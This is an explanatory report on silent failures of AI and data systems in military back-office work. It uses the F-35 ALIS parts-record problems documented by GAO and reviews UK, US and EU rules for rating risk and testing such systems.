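# Silent failures of AI in military administration and logistics

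## What a silent failure in military back-office AI is

Mundane AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for administrative and support work, such as paperwork, personnel, maintenance and supply. The term excludes weapons and targeting. A silent failure of mundane AI is a wrong output that looks normal and triggers no alarm, so people act on it before anyone notices the error. A loud failure is obvious at once, as when a program crashes, a database rejects an entry or a ministry cancels a project.

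Military back-office AI includes systems for paperwork, maintenance, personnel and supply. The US Department of Defense has GAMECHANGER, a search tool that finds the policies relevant to a task and points out where they conflict. It uses a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to process and produce language. For maintenance, the US Air Force has the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), which uses machine learning to predict faults. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military AI by type, describes both systems. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), lists language models in human-resources applications. The US Defense Logistics Agency promotes AI for supply chain risk management, the search for weak points among suppliers before they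 cause a shortage.

Wood and colleagues warn against treating all of these as one thing called "AI", because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. A language model and a fault predictor do fail in different ways, but both produce information that somebody else then uses.

### Silent and loud failures

In paragraph 37 of its directive, the Ministry of Defence divides military AI into robotic systems, which typically move, and digital systems, which pass information to a person or another system. It writes that a digital system's incorrect behaviours "may be more subtle" because its output is typically not physical. Its example is generative AI whose credible but incorrect outputs mislead operators into poor decisions. The ministry gives no data to support this reasoning. A wrong stock figure looks just like a right one, whereas anyone watching can see a robot vehicle drive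 into a ditch. Physical effects follow eventually, when a part is missing from the shelf, but by then few people will connect the shortage with a figure from months earlier.

Software engineers make a similar distinction. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies faults in the software that carries requests between applications and language models. Loud failures produce a signal in ordinary monitoring, such as an error code. In a silent failure, the software returns the normal success code and passes every health check, but the content is wrong. In one case from Pandey and Singh's own tests, two processes handled the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the result back, and the second overwrote the first one's addition. Parts of the conversation were lost, although every request returned a success code. The engineers noticed only because a separate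 measure of answer quality had dropped.

Pandey and Singh argue that silent failures persist because no alarm brings engineers to repair them, as happens with loud ones. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it cannot show how common either kind is. It also considers only whether monitoring software detects a failure. For a failure to be silent in a military office, the staff must also miss the error and then act on it.

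### Four conditions that keep an error silent

For a failure to be silent, the output has to be well formed and plausible. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. That figure probably overstates how many users were fooled, since some will have noticed the problem and left. In conversations of more than one turn, the share was 50%. Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the users' prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the large majority of the remaining failures were invisible.

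A plausible error can be as small as a changed term. Wood and colleagues note that in policy texts, a language model may replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary speech but something different in law. A plausible error can also be a complete invention. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and ran. In one, a bug saved an error page in place of news items. The language model turned the error text into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it out in a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

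Next, nobody compares the output with ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the system. For a stock record, ground truth is a count of the shelf, not a second printout from the same database. Often nobody is in a position to make the comparison. *Robust and Resilient Logistics Operations in a Degraded Information Environment* (Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of corrupted US Air Force data, notes that many supply transactions run without any human seeing them.

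Automated checks catch silent failures only if they measure the right thing. People found about 70% of Wu's incidents by looking at the output, while the automated checks showed no problem during most of them. Wu selected incidents for having a silent phase, so the study cannot show how often failures are silent. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a case in which measured accuracy held steady at 0.86 to 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of the outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5, a change that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed. The data used to check an AI's output may also be imprecise. According to the U.S. Army's *Automating Reporting for Better AI*, soldiers still measure the fuel in a tanker with a wooden stick and report their own maintenance hours.

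The third condition is that the harm comes later, or to someone else. Snyder and colleagues mention a real case in which the Air Force sent a valid part for a weapon system still in service to be demilitarised, that is, made unusable for military purposes. They observe that the worker who carries out such an order cannot be expected to recognise the mistake, because the people who know the part is still needed are higher up. In Wu's far smaller system, failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and those that lasted longest were at the connections between components, where no test ran.

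Finally, other systems reuse the output. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what repeated reuse does to a document. They gave 19 language models pairs of editing tasks in which the second undoes the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense and then merging the files again. A perfect model would return the original. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models of the time had corrupted 25% of the content on average, through sparse but severe errors. Early scores did little to predict later ones. Between the second edit and the twentieth, one model fell from 91.5 to 48.3 out of 100, and another from 91.1 to 64.1. Stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages are already dated, but small losses still add up when each step starts from the previous step's result.

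Of the four conditions, plausibility and the lack of a comparison are enough to hide an error on the day it occurs, while delay and reuse determine how long it stays hidden and how much damage it does. Snyder and colleagues list what must happen for someone to detect bad data: a person or program must be exposed to it, it must differ from what is normal, the observer must have the expertise to see that, and a human observer must also have a reason to report it. That last requirement also matters for the definition of a silent failure.

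### One wrong part record

Every figure in this example is invented. At the start of January a depot receives 12 fuel pumps for a transport aircraft, and a clerk types 21. The form accepts the entry, because 21 is an ordinary quantity for that part. Squadrons use two pumps a month and the manufacturer takes five months to deliver. The depot's ordering software, which relies on an AI forecast of demand, therefore recommends a purchase when stock falls to ten.

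With the true count, the software would have recommended an order at the end of January, and new pumps would have arrived at the end of June, just as the old ones ran out. Because the count is wrong, it recommends nothing in January. A planner reviews the list of recommended purchases every week but has no reason to question the pump, which isn't on it. The false stock figure is also copied into a readiness report, and headquarters plans a summer exercise around it. The recorded stock falls to ten only in mid-June, when the software recommends an order. In July a mechanic asks for a pump, but the shelf is empty, although the screen shows nine. The new pumps will arrive in mid-November.

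The failure became apparent at the stores counter six months after the typing error. A shelf count in any earlier month would have exposed it. The forecast of two pumps a month was right throughout, so a tester who examined only the forecasting model would have passed it. The system failed by not making a recommendation, which is harder to notice than a bad recommendation.

Waller (2026), a professor of supply chain management, gives a similar hypothetical example in *Precision Sustainment Is a Quality Problem Masquerading as an AI Problem*. A part is in the theatre of operations but not where the system shows it, so a convoy makes a wasted trip and a unit misses its chance to repair. Waller concludes that AI amplified the error but did not cause it. Hultz, in *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption*, describes much the same problem in real programmes. Oversight reviews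 found that the technology often worked as intended but the data around it did not, and outputs still "appeared precise".

### Terms for describing errors

A system that predicts events can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning about something that was not going to happen, such as one that leads mechanics to remove a healthy pump. A miss is an event the system did not warn of. Either can be a silent failure. If mechanics replace a part because of a warning and scrap it unexamined, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Misses can also be absent from the records because, as Wood and colleagues note, a catastrophic failure may destroy the data along with the aircraft.

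The base rate is how often the predicted event happens in the whole population, such as the share of a fleet's pumps that fail in a year. It matters most when it is low. A program that never gave a warning would then be right about nearly every pump but useless. Even a fairly good program may produce more false alarms than true ones, because healthy pumps far outnumber failing ones.

Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate even though its code is unchanged. War is one cause. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* suggests that changed wartime circumstances could require different approaches to modelling, though regular retraining can help a model adapt. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed an AI system and in which they showed that it works. A fault predictor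 shown to work only on aircraft in a mild climate is outside its domain on the first day of a desert deployment, before any drift has occurred.

People lose track of what is normal in the same way. Snyder and colleagues imagine spare parts for the F-22 fighter going to a base that has no F-22s. Somebody might well question the shipment in peacetime, but during a deployment workers could assume that the aircraft were on their way and that nobody had told them.

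### What does not count, and a hard case

A bad outcome does not by itself make a prediction wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives an engine a one-in-twenty chance of failing during a deployment, and the engine fails. To judge the prediction, one must look at all the engines with the same rating. If about one in twenty failed, the model was sound and the commander was unlucky. If one in four failed, the ratings were wrong, and the model's failure was silent for as long as people relied on them.

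Deliberate tampering is a separate matter because someone intends the harm, although the corrupted record may look exactly like a clerk's mistake. Snyder and colleagues therefore want staff to report suspect data first and leave the question of accident or attack to a later evaluation. Routine errors are random and seldom cascade into a major operational problem, but an attacker can look for the small change that does the most damage. An attack may also require specialists to isolate systems and preserve evidence.

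An error is also not silent when the staff know about it and work around it. If storekeepers know that a program counts returned parts twice and subtract the extra ones by hand, the fault makes extra work for them but does not mislead them.

That exclusion depends on who has noticed the error. In "before anyone notices", "anyone" has to mean anyone who makes the decision that rests on the output, or who can correct it. Suppose maintainers know that a fault predictor is wrong about one type of gearbox and ignore its warnings. Fleet managers, several levels up, trust the same predictions when they buy gearboxes and promise aircraft for operations. The managers make the same bad purchase as they would if nobody knew, so the same output is a known error in the hangar and a silent failure at headquarters. Wu uses a similar test, counting a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches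 a human in a form they can act on.

Whether a failure is silent then depends on the organisation as much as on the software, so the same program might fail silently in one air force and not in another. According to Snyder and colleagues, workers may prefer to look as if they have everything under control, units may keep their problems to themselves, and both tendencies are likely to grow in wartime, when leaders want the job done without complaints. Because the maintainers also quietly correct for the gearbox predictions, the aircraft keep flying and the predictor appears to headquarters to be working. Anyone approving such a system has to ask both the people who use it every day and the people who spend money on its predictions what they know about its errors.

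## What the F-35's logistics software shows about bad records

Something close to the gearbox example has happened with the F-35 fighter. The aircraft depends on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), software from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, that has managed maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training since 2009. Maintainers found that records in ALIS were often wrong and worked around them. Partly because of these workarounds, senior officials could not tell how much the errors cost. Most of the public evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress.

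### How a part record can ground an aircraft

GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes ALIS as a set of more than 65 applications. After a flight, maintainers load data from a portable memory device into the squadron's server, which passes it through a national server to a central one that Lockheed Martin owns. Some parts also have an electronic record of their history and the hours left before maintainers must replace them.

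Under F-35 policy, an aircraft may fly only when it is electronically "complete", meaning that ALIS holds the records of its installed parts. When a record is missing, wrong or corrupt, ALIS can mark the aircraft as grounded even if the part is sound and correctly fitted. The rule is reasonable because a mechanic can't usually tell by looking at a part how many hours it has flown, so the record is the main evidence of how much life is left. But because ALIS checks the record and not the part, a grounding may mean that a part has reached its limit or only that a supplier failed to send a file.

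Missing files were common. GAO cites a 2019 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found that 213 of 263 spare parts one base received in June 2018, or 81%, had no electronic record. One cause was that the companies entering the data did not depend on it. Defense News' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* reports the Pentagon's chief weapons tester's finding that contractors did not always enter information correctly because they did not use ALIS for their own work. Lockheed Martin began using ALIS on its own F-35 production floor only in March 2018, more than eight years after the first release.

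### What users told GAO

For the 2020 review, GAO's auditors visited five of the ten US bases with F-35s. They chose bases to cover the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, as well as training, testing and operational units. They spoke with more than 160 users, including pilots, maintainers and supply staff, in interviews and group discussions, and sent a short questionnaire to the other five bases. With one exception, the problems on GAO's list are those that at least one group of users raised at every base the auditors visited.

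Inaccurate or missing data was on that list. At one base, users reported anywhere from zero to 400 problems a week with electronic records over six months in 2019. An inspector who looked only at a quiet week's reports could have missed the problem. Users at all five bases did not always trust ALIS, so they kept their own records of things it should have captured, such as inspection deadlines. At one base, users estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five people. An Air Force base had 20 people working full time to follow up problems with ALIS and press the contractor to solve them.

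These numbers are users' own estimates, each from a single base. GAO did not pick the bases at random, so the numbers can't be extrapolated to the whole fleet. Users at all five bases agreed that part records were unreliable, which is stronger evidence than any one of the figures. They also said that ALIS had become faster over the previous five years, so they were reporting improvements as well as problems.

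*Update on the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2015), the record of a House Armed Services Committee hearing that April, includes a separate figure, a false-positive rate of 80%. This probably means that four in five warnings were false. Representative Michael Turner, who chaired the hearing, said he had heard the figure from staff during a visit to Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Sean Stackley, an assistant secretary of the Navy, replied that he did not know whether 80% was exactly right but that the issue was "very real".

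The 80% figure that Turner heard about probably concerns the aircraft's own diagnostics, not part records. According to the aviation news service AIN (2015), Lockheed Martin acknowledged that maintainers at Eglin were getting many false health codes (fault reports from the aircraft) on jets with early software. The company said that jets with the next version showed a 50% improvement. The 80% is therefore unrelated to the inspector general's 81%, and neither number is an error rate for ALIS as a whole.

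### A false grounding and a worn part

Turner worried that staff might grow complacent after false warnings and dismiss real ones, and that nobody knew how many faults ALIS was failing to report. Part records can likewise cause both false alarms and misses, but maintainers are far more likely to notice the false alarms.

When ALIS wrongly grounds a sound aircraft, maintainers notice and investigate because they want to fly it. Often they already know that the part is safe. GAO reports that at one base, unresolved requests for help with ALIS kept aircraft on the ground for 9,262 hours in a year, or 9% of possible flight hours. Most of those requests concerned missing or inaccurate part records.

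A miss, in which ALIS fails to flag a worn part, is much harder to notice. Defense News' *Inventory management failures are grounding F-35 jets* draws on internal documents from the F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the aircraft for the US services and their foreign partners. Some parts did not appear in ALIS after installation as they should have, and the program office called these gaps "holes". ALIS collected no data on how squadrons used such a part, so the part could wear out under heavy use without ever being flagged as a risk. Users did not always detect the gap, and the problem might become apparent only once it was acute.

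An example with invented figures shows why a partly wrong record can be worse than a missing one. Maintainers must replace a type of hydraulic actuator after 1,000 flight hours. One has flown 800 hours, but its record shows only 500 because part of its history is missing. When a squadron fits it to another aircraft, ALIS finds a record, treats the aircraft as complete and clears it to fly. After 200 more hours the actuator reaches its real limit, but the record shows 300 hours left, so the aircraft flies those hours with an overdue part and no warning. If the whole record had been missing, ALIS would have grounded the aircraft on the first day.

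The program office's documents explain how the software can fail to flag a worn part, but Defense News doesn't report how many worn parts went unflagged or mention any resulting accident. The true number could be small, but the available counts can't show whether it is, because they include only problems that somebody noticed.

For the same reason, an improvement in those counts does not necessarily mean that fewer records are wrong. Greg Ulmer, who ran the F-35 programme at Lockheed Martin, told Defense News that better automated vetting of data had halved the problems since 2017. A person familiar with the programme described one such check, which stops the company from shipping a part that has no electronic log. That should prevent many false groundings, but it would not stop the actuator, which has a log with the wrong hours in it.

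The Pentagon's tester found that two applications in ALIS could give conflicting answers about whether an aircraft was fit for a mission, a fault that officials had known about since 2012. The conflicts were a nuisance for users, but they also exposed errors, since at least one of the applications had to be wrong. If both applications copy the same wrong record, their answers match and users get no such warning.

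### How workarounds hide the fault from managers

Squadron leaders can fly an aircraft that ALIS has grounded. Users at one base told GAO that their leaders commonly did so with more than 20 inaccurate or missing records on a single aircraft. The practice varied by base and by type of part. One commander generally made maintainers correct the data first, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly without the corrected data and accept the risk.

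Each of these decisions may be sensible, since the people making them often know the part is good. But once the aircraft flies, it counts as available, and the statistics that reach headquarters show no sign of a problem. Only two bases had begun to track how ALIS affected their aircraft. One blamed it for 16,221 hours on the ground in a year, or 2% of possible flight hours, and the other for 3,246 hours, or 0.5%. Officials at both bases said the figures left out the occasions when commanders let aircraft fly anyway. The figures also omitted the work maintainers did to get around the software.

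GAO found that when ALIS kept a jet on the ground, the case was counted under the existing categories of supply or maintenance in official statistics, which masked the effect of ALIS on readiness. A manager who read those statistics might reasonably buy more parts or hire more mechanics, but neither would correct the bad records.

Testing did not fill the gap, because the Defense Department had never defined how well ALIS should perform. Testers mainly checked whether each new version was better than the last, for example in how quickly a screen downloaded. GAO had recommended performance measures in 2014, but there were still none five years later, so its auditors concluded only that ALIS "may or may not" be having a notable effect on the fleet's availability. Defense News reported that the Air Force named ALIS data problems among its top five causes of unavailable aircraft, but nobody was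 collecting the fleet-wide data that could confirm the ranking.

Workarounds can also cause new errors. Users at one base feared that they would overlook a critical item in the spreadsheets they kept by hand. Others pointed out that squadrons that ignore alerts about bad records may also ignore a genuine alert. On an aircraft with 20 known bad records, a twenty-first warning about a part that has expired looks like all the others. If the squadron ignores it, the result is the same as if ALIS had issued no warning.

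A log of overrides would have given managers much of the information they lacked. For each grounding that a commander set aside, the log would need to show which record was at fault, who made the decision and what maintainers found when they next inspected the part. Managers could then see how often the alarms were false, and if a few parts proved faulty, they would know that the habit of overriding was dangerous.

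### From ALIS to ODIN

By March 2020 the Defense Department had decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), a cloud-based system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that month that ODIN could be fully operational by December 2022. The F-35 Joint Program Office and Lockheed Martin installed the first 14 sets of new computers between July 2021 and January 2022. These could run both the old ALIS software and future ODIN applications, but Inside Defense noted that nobody could say when the ODIN software would arrive. The start of the software rollout later slipped to 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025*.

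The move was still under way in February 2026, when the Navy placed a further $47.6 million order with Lockheed Martin for work due to finish by December. *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that ALIS software runs about twice as fast on the new machines, which fit into two cases weighing 140 pounds together. An old server could weigh more than 800 pounds. Users had asked for speed and portability, which matter on a deployment, but faster hardware doesn't correct wrong records.

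In April 2026, the Defense Department documented a change that is more relevant to silent failures. It now has performance measures for ODIN, including how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks, and a process for measuring how the system affects the fleet's availability. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendations, twelve years after first asking for such measures.

According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (June 2026), the share of time in which US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The share of time in which they could perform all their missions fell from 38% to 25%. The report attributes these declines mainly to shortages of spares, slow repairs, corrosion and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late, so they should not be attributed to bad part records.

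The program office wants an extra $7.3 billion for spare parts and repair materials, but GAO warns that without accurate records the office may buy parts it already owns. Earlier GAO work found that the Defense Department had no records showing how many F-35 parts it had bought or where they all were.

The F-35 program office has started to count parts, but its method has weaknesses. Through fiscal year 2025, it counted only equipment worth more than $1 million. It has not been verifying all the data in its property records, and its 2026 counts relied on data that contractors supplied during site visits. A team that looks for each item on a contractor's list can discover that a listed part is missing, but to find unlisted parts it has to check the items on the shelves against the list.

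A further GAO report, in November 2026, found that officials cannot account for more than 17,000 F-35 parts, worth at least $1.3 billion, according to D'Urso (2026) in *Pentagon Still Cannot Account for Billions of Dollars in F-35 Spare Parts*. The programme has about 26 million parts worth $31 billion at more than 700 sites, so the missing parts make up less than 0.1% of the stock but about 4% of its value. They are worth around $76,000 each on average, compared with about $1,200 for the whole stock. The programme office began its search with its most expensive equipment, which may explain part of that difference.

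Errors also turned up in an ordinary office spreadsheet, which the program office used to calculate performance bonuses for Lockheed Martin. They came to light only because outside auditors from GAO asked how the bonuses had been calculated. The auditors pointed out the errors and eventually received three different versions of the spreadsheet. Officials suspected poor version control and copy-and-paste mistakes. They later matched the payments to the invoices and found no evidence that the errors had affected the payments.

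### Two failures that nobody could overlook

Some US military logistics and personnel software has also failed visibly. The Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) was meant to replace more than 200 older Air Force logistics systems. The Air Force cancelled it in November 2012, after spending more than $1 billion and estimating that completing about a quarter of the original plan would cost another $1.1 billion and take until 2020. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the failure in a 2014 staff report. The Defense Integrated Military Human Resources System (DIMHRS) was meant to handle pay and personnel records for all the services. GAO criticised the Defense Department's management of the system's requirements in 2005, and the department cancelled the system in 2010, after more than a decade of work.

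Both projects failed visibly and still wasted a great deal of money. But the services kept using their older systems, so the failed software did not fill their records with errors. Each project also ended on a definite date, and investigators could add up its total cost. ALIS had no such total. The program office could not tell GAO how much it had spent on the system over the years, even leaving out the cost of manual tracking and grounded aircraft.

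ALIS survived because squadrons completed deployments with it and maintainers kept aircraft flying despite its errors. An official who asked only whether a system had arrived on time and was in daily use would have rejected ECSS and DIMHRS and approved ALIS.

### What carries over to AI

ALIS was largely conventional software. It grounded an aircraft when records were missing because a programmer had written that rule, not because a model had learned it from data. Its history therefore cannot show how often an AI system will be wrong, and neither the 400 problems a week nor the 80% is a forecast for any other product.

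The lessons about people and records also apply to AI, because they do not depend on how the software reaches its answer. An AI system that uses the same part histories will have the same gaps in its data. Maintainers will still complain when the software wrongly grounds an aircraft and fail to notice a worn part that the software shows as healthy. Commanders will still override warnings they distrust, and unless someone records those decisions, headquarters will see only that the aircraft flew.

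AI could make missing records harder to notice. When a record is missing, ALIS grounds the aircraft, which is crude but prompts someone to look for the file. Many statistical models can instead estimate a missing value from similar cases. If engineers replaced the ALIS rule with such a model, there would be fewer false groundings, which users would welcome, but some aircraft would fly based on estimates that look just like measurements. A language model that staff use to complete part records could create the same problem by filling in a believable number of hours. Designers can reduce this danger by marking every estimated value and by not allowing models to estimate hours for safety-critical parts.

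Errors in old records can also distort the predictions of a model trained on them. In the invented example, suppose the actuator breaks at 1,000 hours but its record shows 700. A model trained on such records to predict faults would learn that actuators fail earlier than they do, and would recommend replacing good ones. Similarly, a model trained on the official reasons for groundings would count those caused by ALIS errors as parts shortages.

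Conventional software is easier to repair than a learned model. When ALIS wrongly grounds a jet, an engineer can trace the decision to a particular record, correct it and expect the warning to clear. A learned model's output may depend on thousands of past cases, and correcting one of them may change nothing. A model can also drift, unlike a rule that grounds an aircraft when a record is missing, although the quality of the records may change.

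Maintainers may also trust a better system more than they trusted ALIS, which was wrong so often and so visibly that they stopped believing it and kept their own records. With less reason to keep those records, they would be more exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. One base spent thousands of hours on manual tracking that ALIS should have made unnecessary, but the spreadsheets also gave its maintainers something to compare ALIS with. Anyone who approves a replacement because it will save those hours has to arrange another comparison, such as regularly checking a random sample of parts against their records.

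## Rating a system's risk and finding the rules that apply

Checking parts against their records takes staff time, and a headquarters with dozens of AI tools can't check every tool equally closely. It has to work out which tools could do serious damage before anyone noticed, and which rules govern how it tests them.

### The first steps

Rating risk starts with a list of every AI system in use. In the cover note to its directive JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence asks its organisations to identify the AI they already use as well as what they are developing or planning. Tools already in use can be the hardest to find. A supplier may add a forecasting feature to stock software in a routine update, or a clerk may paste personnel notes into a chatbot. Neither involves a purchase that an approver would see, so whoever compiles the list should ask each office how it produces its figures and reports,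 as well as which AI products it has bought.

Each system needs a written statement of its purpose and its operational design domain. A statement such as "recommends monthly orders for 4,000 types of part at three home bases" (an invented example) gives a tester something to measure and shows that an overseas base is outside the domain, whereas "supports logistics" is too vague to test. For back-office software, the boundary is often in the data, which may cover only one type of form, one version of an aircraft or one branch of the service.

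The next step is to trace the output to the decision it informs. The person who reads it first is often not the one who acts on it. In the fuel pump case, a wrong stock figure ended up in the plan for a summer exercise. The ministry recommends identifying what sources of information an operator has besides the AI. If there are none, nobody can catch an error by checking the output against another source.

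The team has enough information to rate the risk only at this point. After rating it, and before any testing begins, the team should write down what evidence would justify approval and what result would mean rejection, because a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that the system passes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much choices about setup and measurement matter when testing AI. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable setups, and compared the answers with labels from human coders. The main setup was right 69.6% of the time. Counting only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised that to 79.0% without changing any labels. A rule for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer flagged 0.9% of answers under one setup and 41.0% under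 another. Yorke also read 37 British and EU policy documents. They say organisations should test AI but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies, so a team usually has to set its own pass mark.

### What JSP 936 covers

Part 1 of JSP 936 binds all Ministry of Defence staff. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended ones. In general, it applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys to meet a specific defence need. The ministry's examples include human-resources language models and decision-support tools for logistics planning. Part 1 excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot "where the risk associated with the resulting material is low". Users of the excluded tools remain responsible for checking the tools' output.

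The office-tool exclusion therefore depends on the document, not the product. An officer may use the same assistant for a canteen notice and a readiness return, and only the notice is clearly out of scope. Whoever writes a document also has to guess how others will use it. Someone may later use a seemingly harmless meeting summary as the record of a decision to extend the life of a part. An organisation could avoid many of these guesses by listing the kinds of document for which staff may use the tool freely and treating everything else as in scope.

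### Five ratings and who approves them

Each use of AI must have an overall risk rating that combines impact with likelihood. There are five levels.

| Rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The main budget-holding organisation that owns the system, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees that approve requirements and investments |
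| Severe or critical | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |

The Ministry of Defence calls these ethical risk ratings, but they also cover a stock forecast that is merely wrong, because reliability is one of the ministry's ethical principles. For anything rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

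Approval depends on the rating for residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all controls are in place and "working as intended". That assumption is weak for silent failures because the usual control on a back-office tool is a person who reads its output, and people miss errors that look normal. Counting that person as a working control could lower a rating from major to moderate and move the approval from a defence-wide committee to a local manager, although nobody has measured how many errors the person catches. It would be safer to rate the system both with and without the human check and use the higher rating until reviewers have been tested on known errors deliberately placed in their queue.

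Part 1 does not define how bad an outcome must be to count as major. The ministry left its detailed framework for assessing ethical risk to Part 2. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool for defence AI teams, the Part 2 risk toolkit was not available to the general public. The AI Practitioner's Handbook, a guide from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that the law firm Burges Salmon has summarised, can give suppliers some idea of what the ministry expects. But a team without access to Part 2 has to set its own thresholds, for instance the number of grounded aircraft or days of missing pay.

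### What evidence JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence requires separate training, test and verification data. A model learns from the training data, its developers use the test data to decide when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the result. The separation matters because developers who run the same test repeatedly tend to adjust the model until it passes.

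Separate data files are not enough if they come from the same source. Suppose a depot's records overstate its stock of pumps, and a team divides those records into three sets. All three will contain the overstatement, and a model that reproduces it will be marked correct. The ministry says teams should, where possible, collect verification data separately from training data. For a stock system, that could mean counting the items on the shelves.

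Verification must also cover the whole design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and the team must show that the system behaves safely when an input falls outside that domain. A robot vehicle can do this by stopping. A demand forecasting system could give no figure for a part it has no history for, or mark the figure as untested. If it gives a figure for its first desert base without any warning, it hasn't behaved safely, even if the figure turns out to be close.

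Where AI replaces people or older software, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent", or as good overall as what it replaces. The ministry gives the example of route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when humans planned the routes. This comparison requires a baseline, which many offices lack because they never counted their clerks' mistakes. Offices should count them while the clerks are still doing the work.

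The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that can't yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The current version, 1.1, dates from November 2024, and the ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists version 1.1 as *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. No later version appears to be public as of early December 2026, but a team should check the government's website before relying on the wording.

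In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published a report on how hard JSP 936 is to apply. They reviewed the directive's requirements using a structured interpretive method and grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, how to manage evidence, how people and AI interact, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive is a foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. A review of the requirements can identify which ones are hard to meet, but it can't measure how often projects fail to meet them.

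### The American rules

The closest US counterpart on testing is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It governs operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. Its parent policy, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), covers systems and services that the department buys through its formal acquisition system. An office that subscribes to an online tool may never enter that process.

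As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI, because procedures for testing it were not yet mature. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A fault predictor or a demand forecast would normally fit that description, but the buyer of a tool that drafts reports has to look elsewhere for a test method.

For the systems it covers, the manual is stricter than JSP 936 about data. Testers must have an independent dataset that shares no examples with the other datasets and that the developers never see. It must include unfamiliar cases and allow for erroneous inputs. This is valuable for back-office systems because a test on clean records would not show what happens when a clerk types 21 instead of 12. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

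Britain and the United States use the same words differently. British "test data" is closest to American validation data, which developers use to tune a model, and British "verification data" is closest to the American independent test set. A buyer whose supplier reports good results "on test data" should therefore ask who had seen the data beforehand.

Instructions and manuals set out what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre for software and cybersecurity. Defence business systems have their own track. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. On any track, a single accuracy score is not enough, because many AI systems are too variable to test exhaustively. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready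 to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues that assurance must also address performance as operating conditions change.

Some rules for civilian agencies also apply to military offices. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. The memo does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, as defined in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code. A system can qualify if, for example, it is an integral part of a weapon, protects classified information or is critical to a military mission. But the mission-critical criterion does not apply to systems used for routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

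An unclassified payroll or promotion system will therefore usually fall under the memo. Logistics software might not, if it handles classified data or is an integral part of an aircraft. The memo's stricter duties, such as testing before deployment and an impact assessment, apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. A promotion screen could well qualify, but a forecast of demand for office chairs would not.

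The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Few offices could collect independent test data in a month, so most need to have it ready before the model comes out.

### The EU's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that organisations market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation is an army or a private contractor. It does apply to systems that also have civilian uses, so a supplier that sells the same personnel software to an army and a supermarket chain has to comply, and a military system comes within the Act's scope if a civilian agency borrows it for disaster relief.

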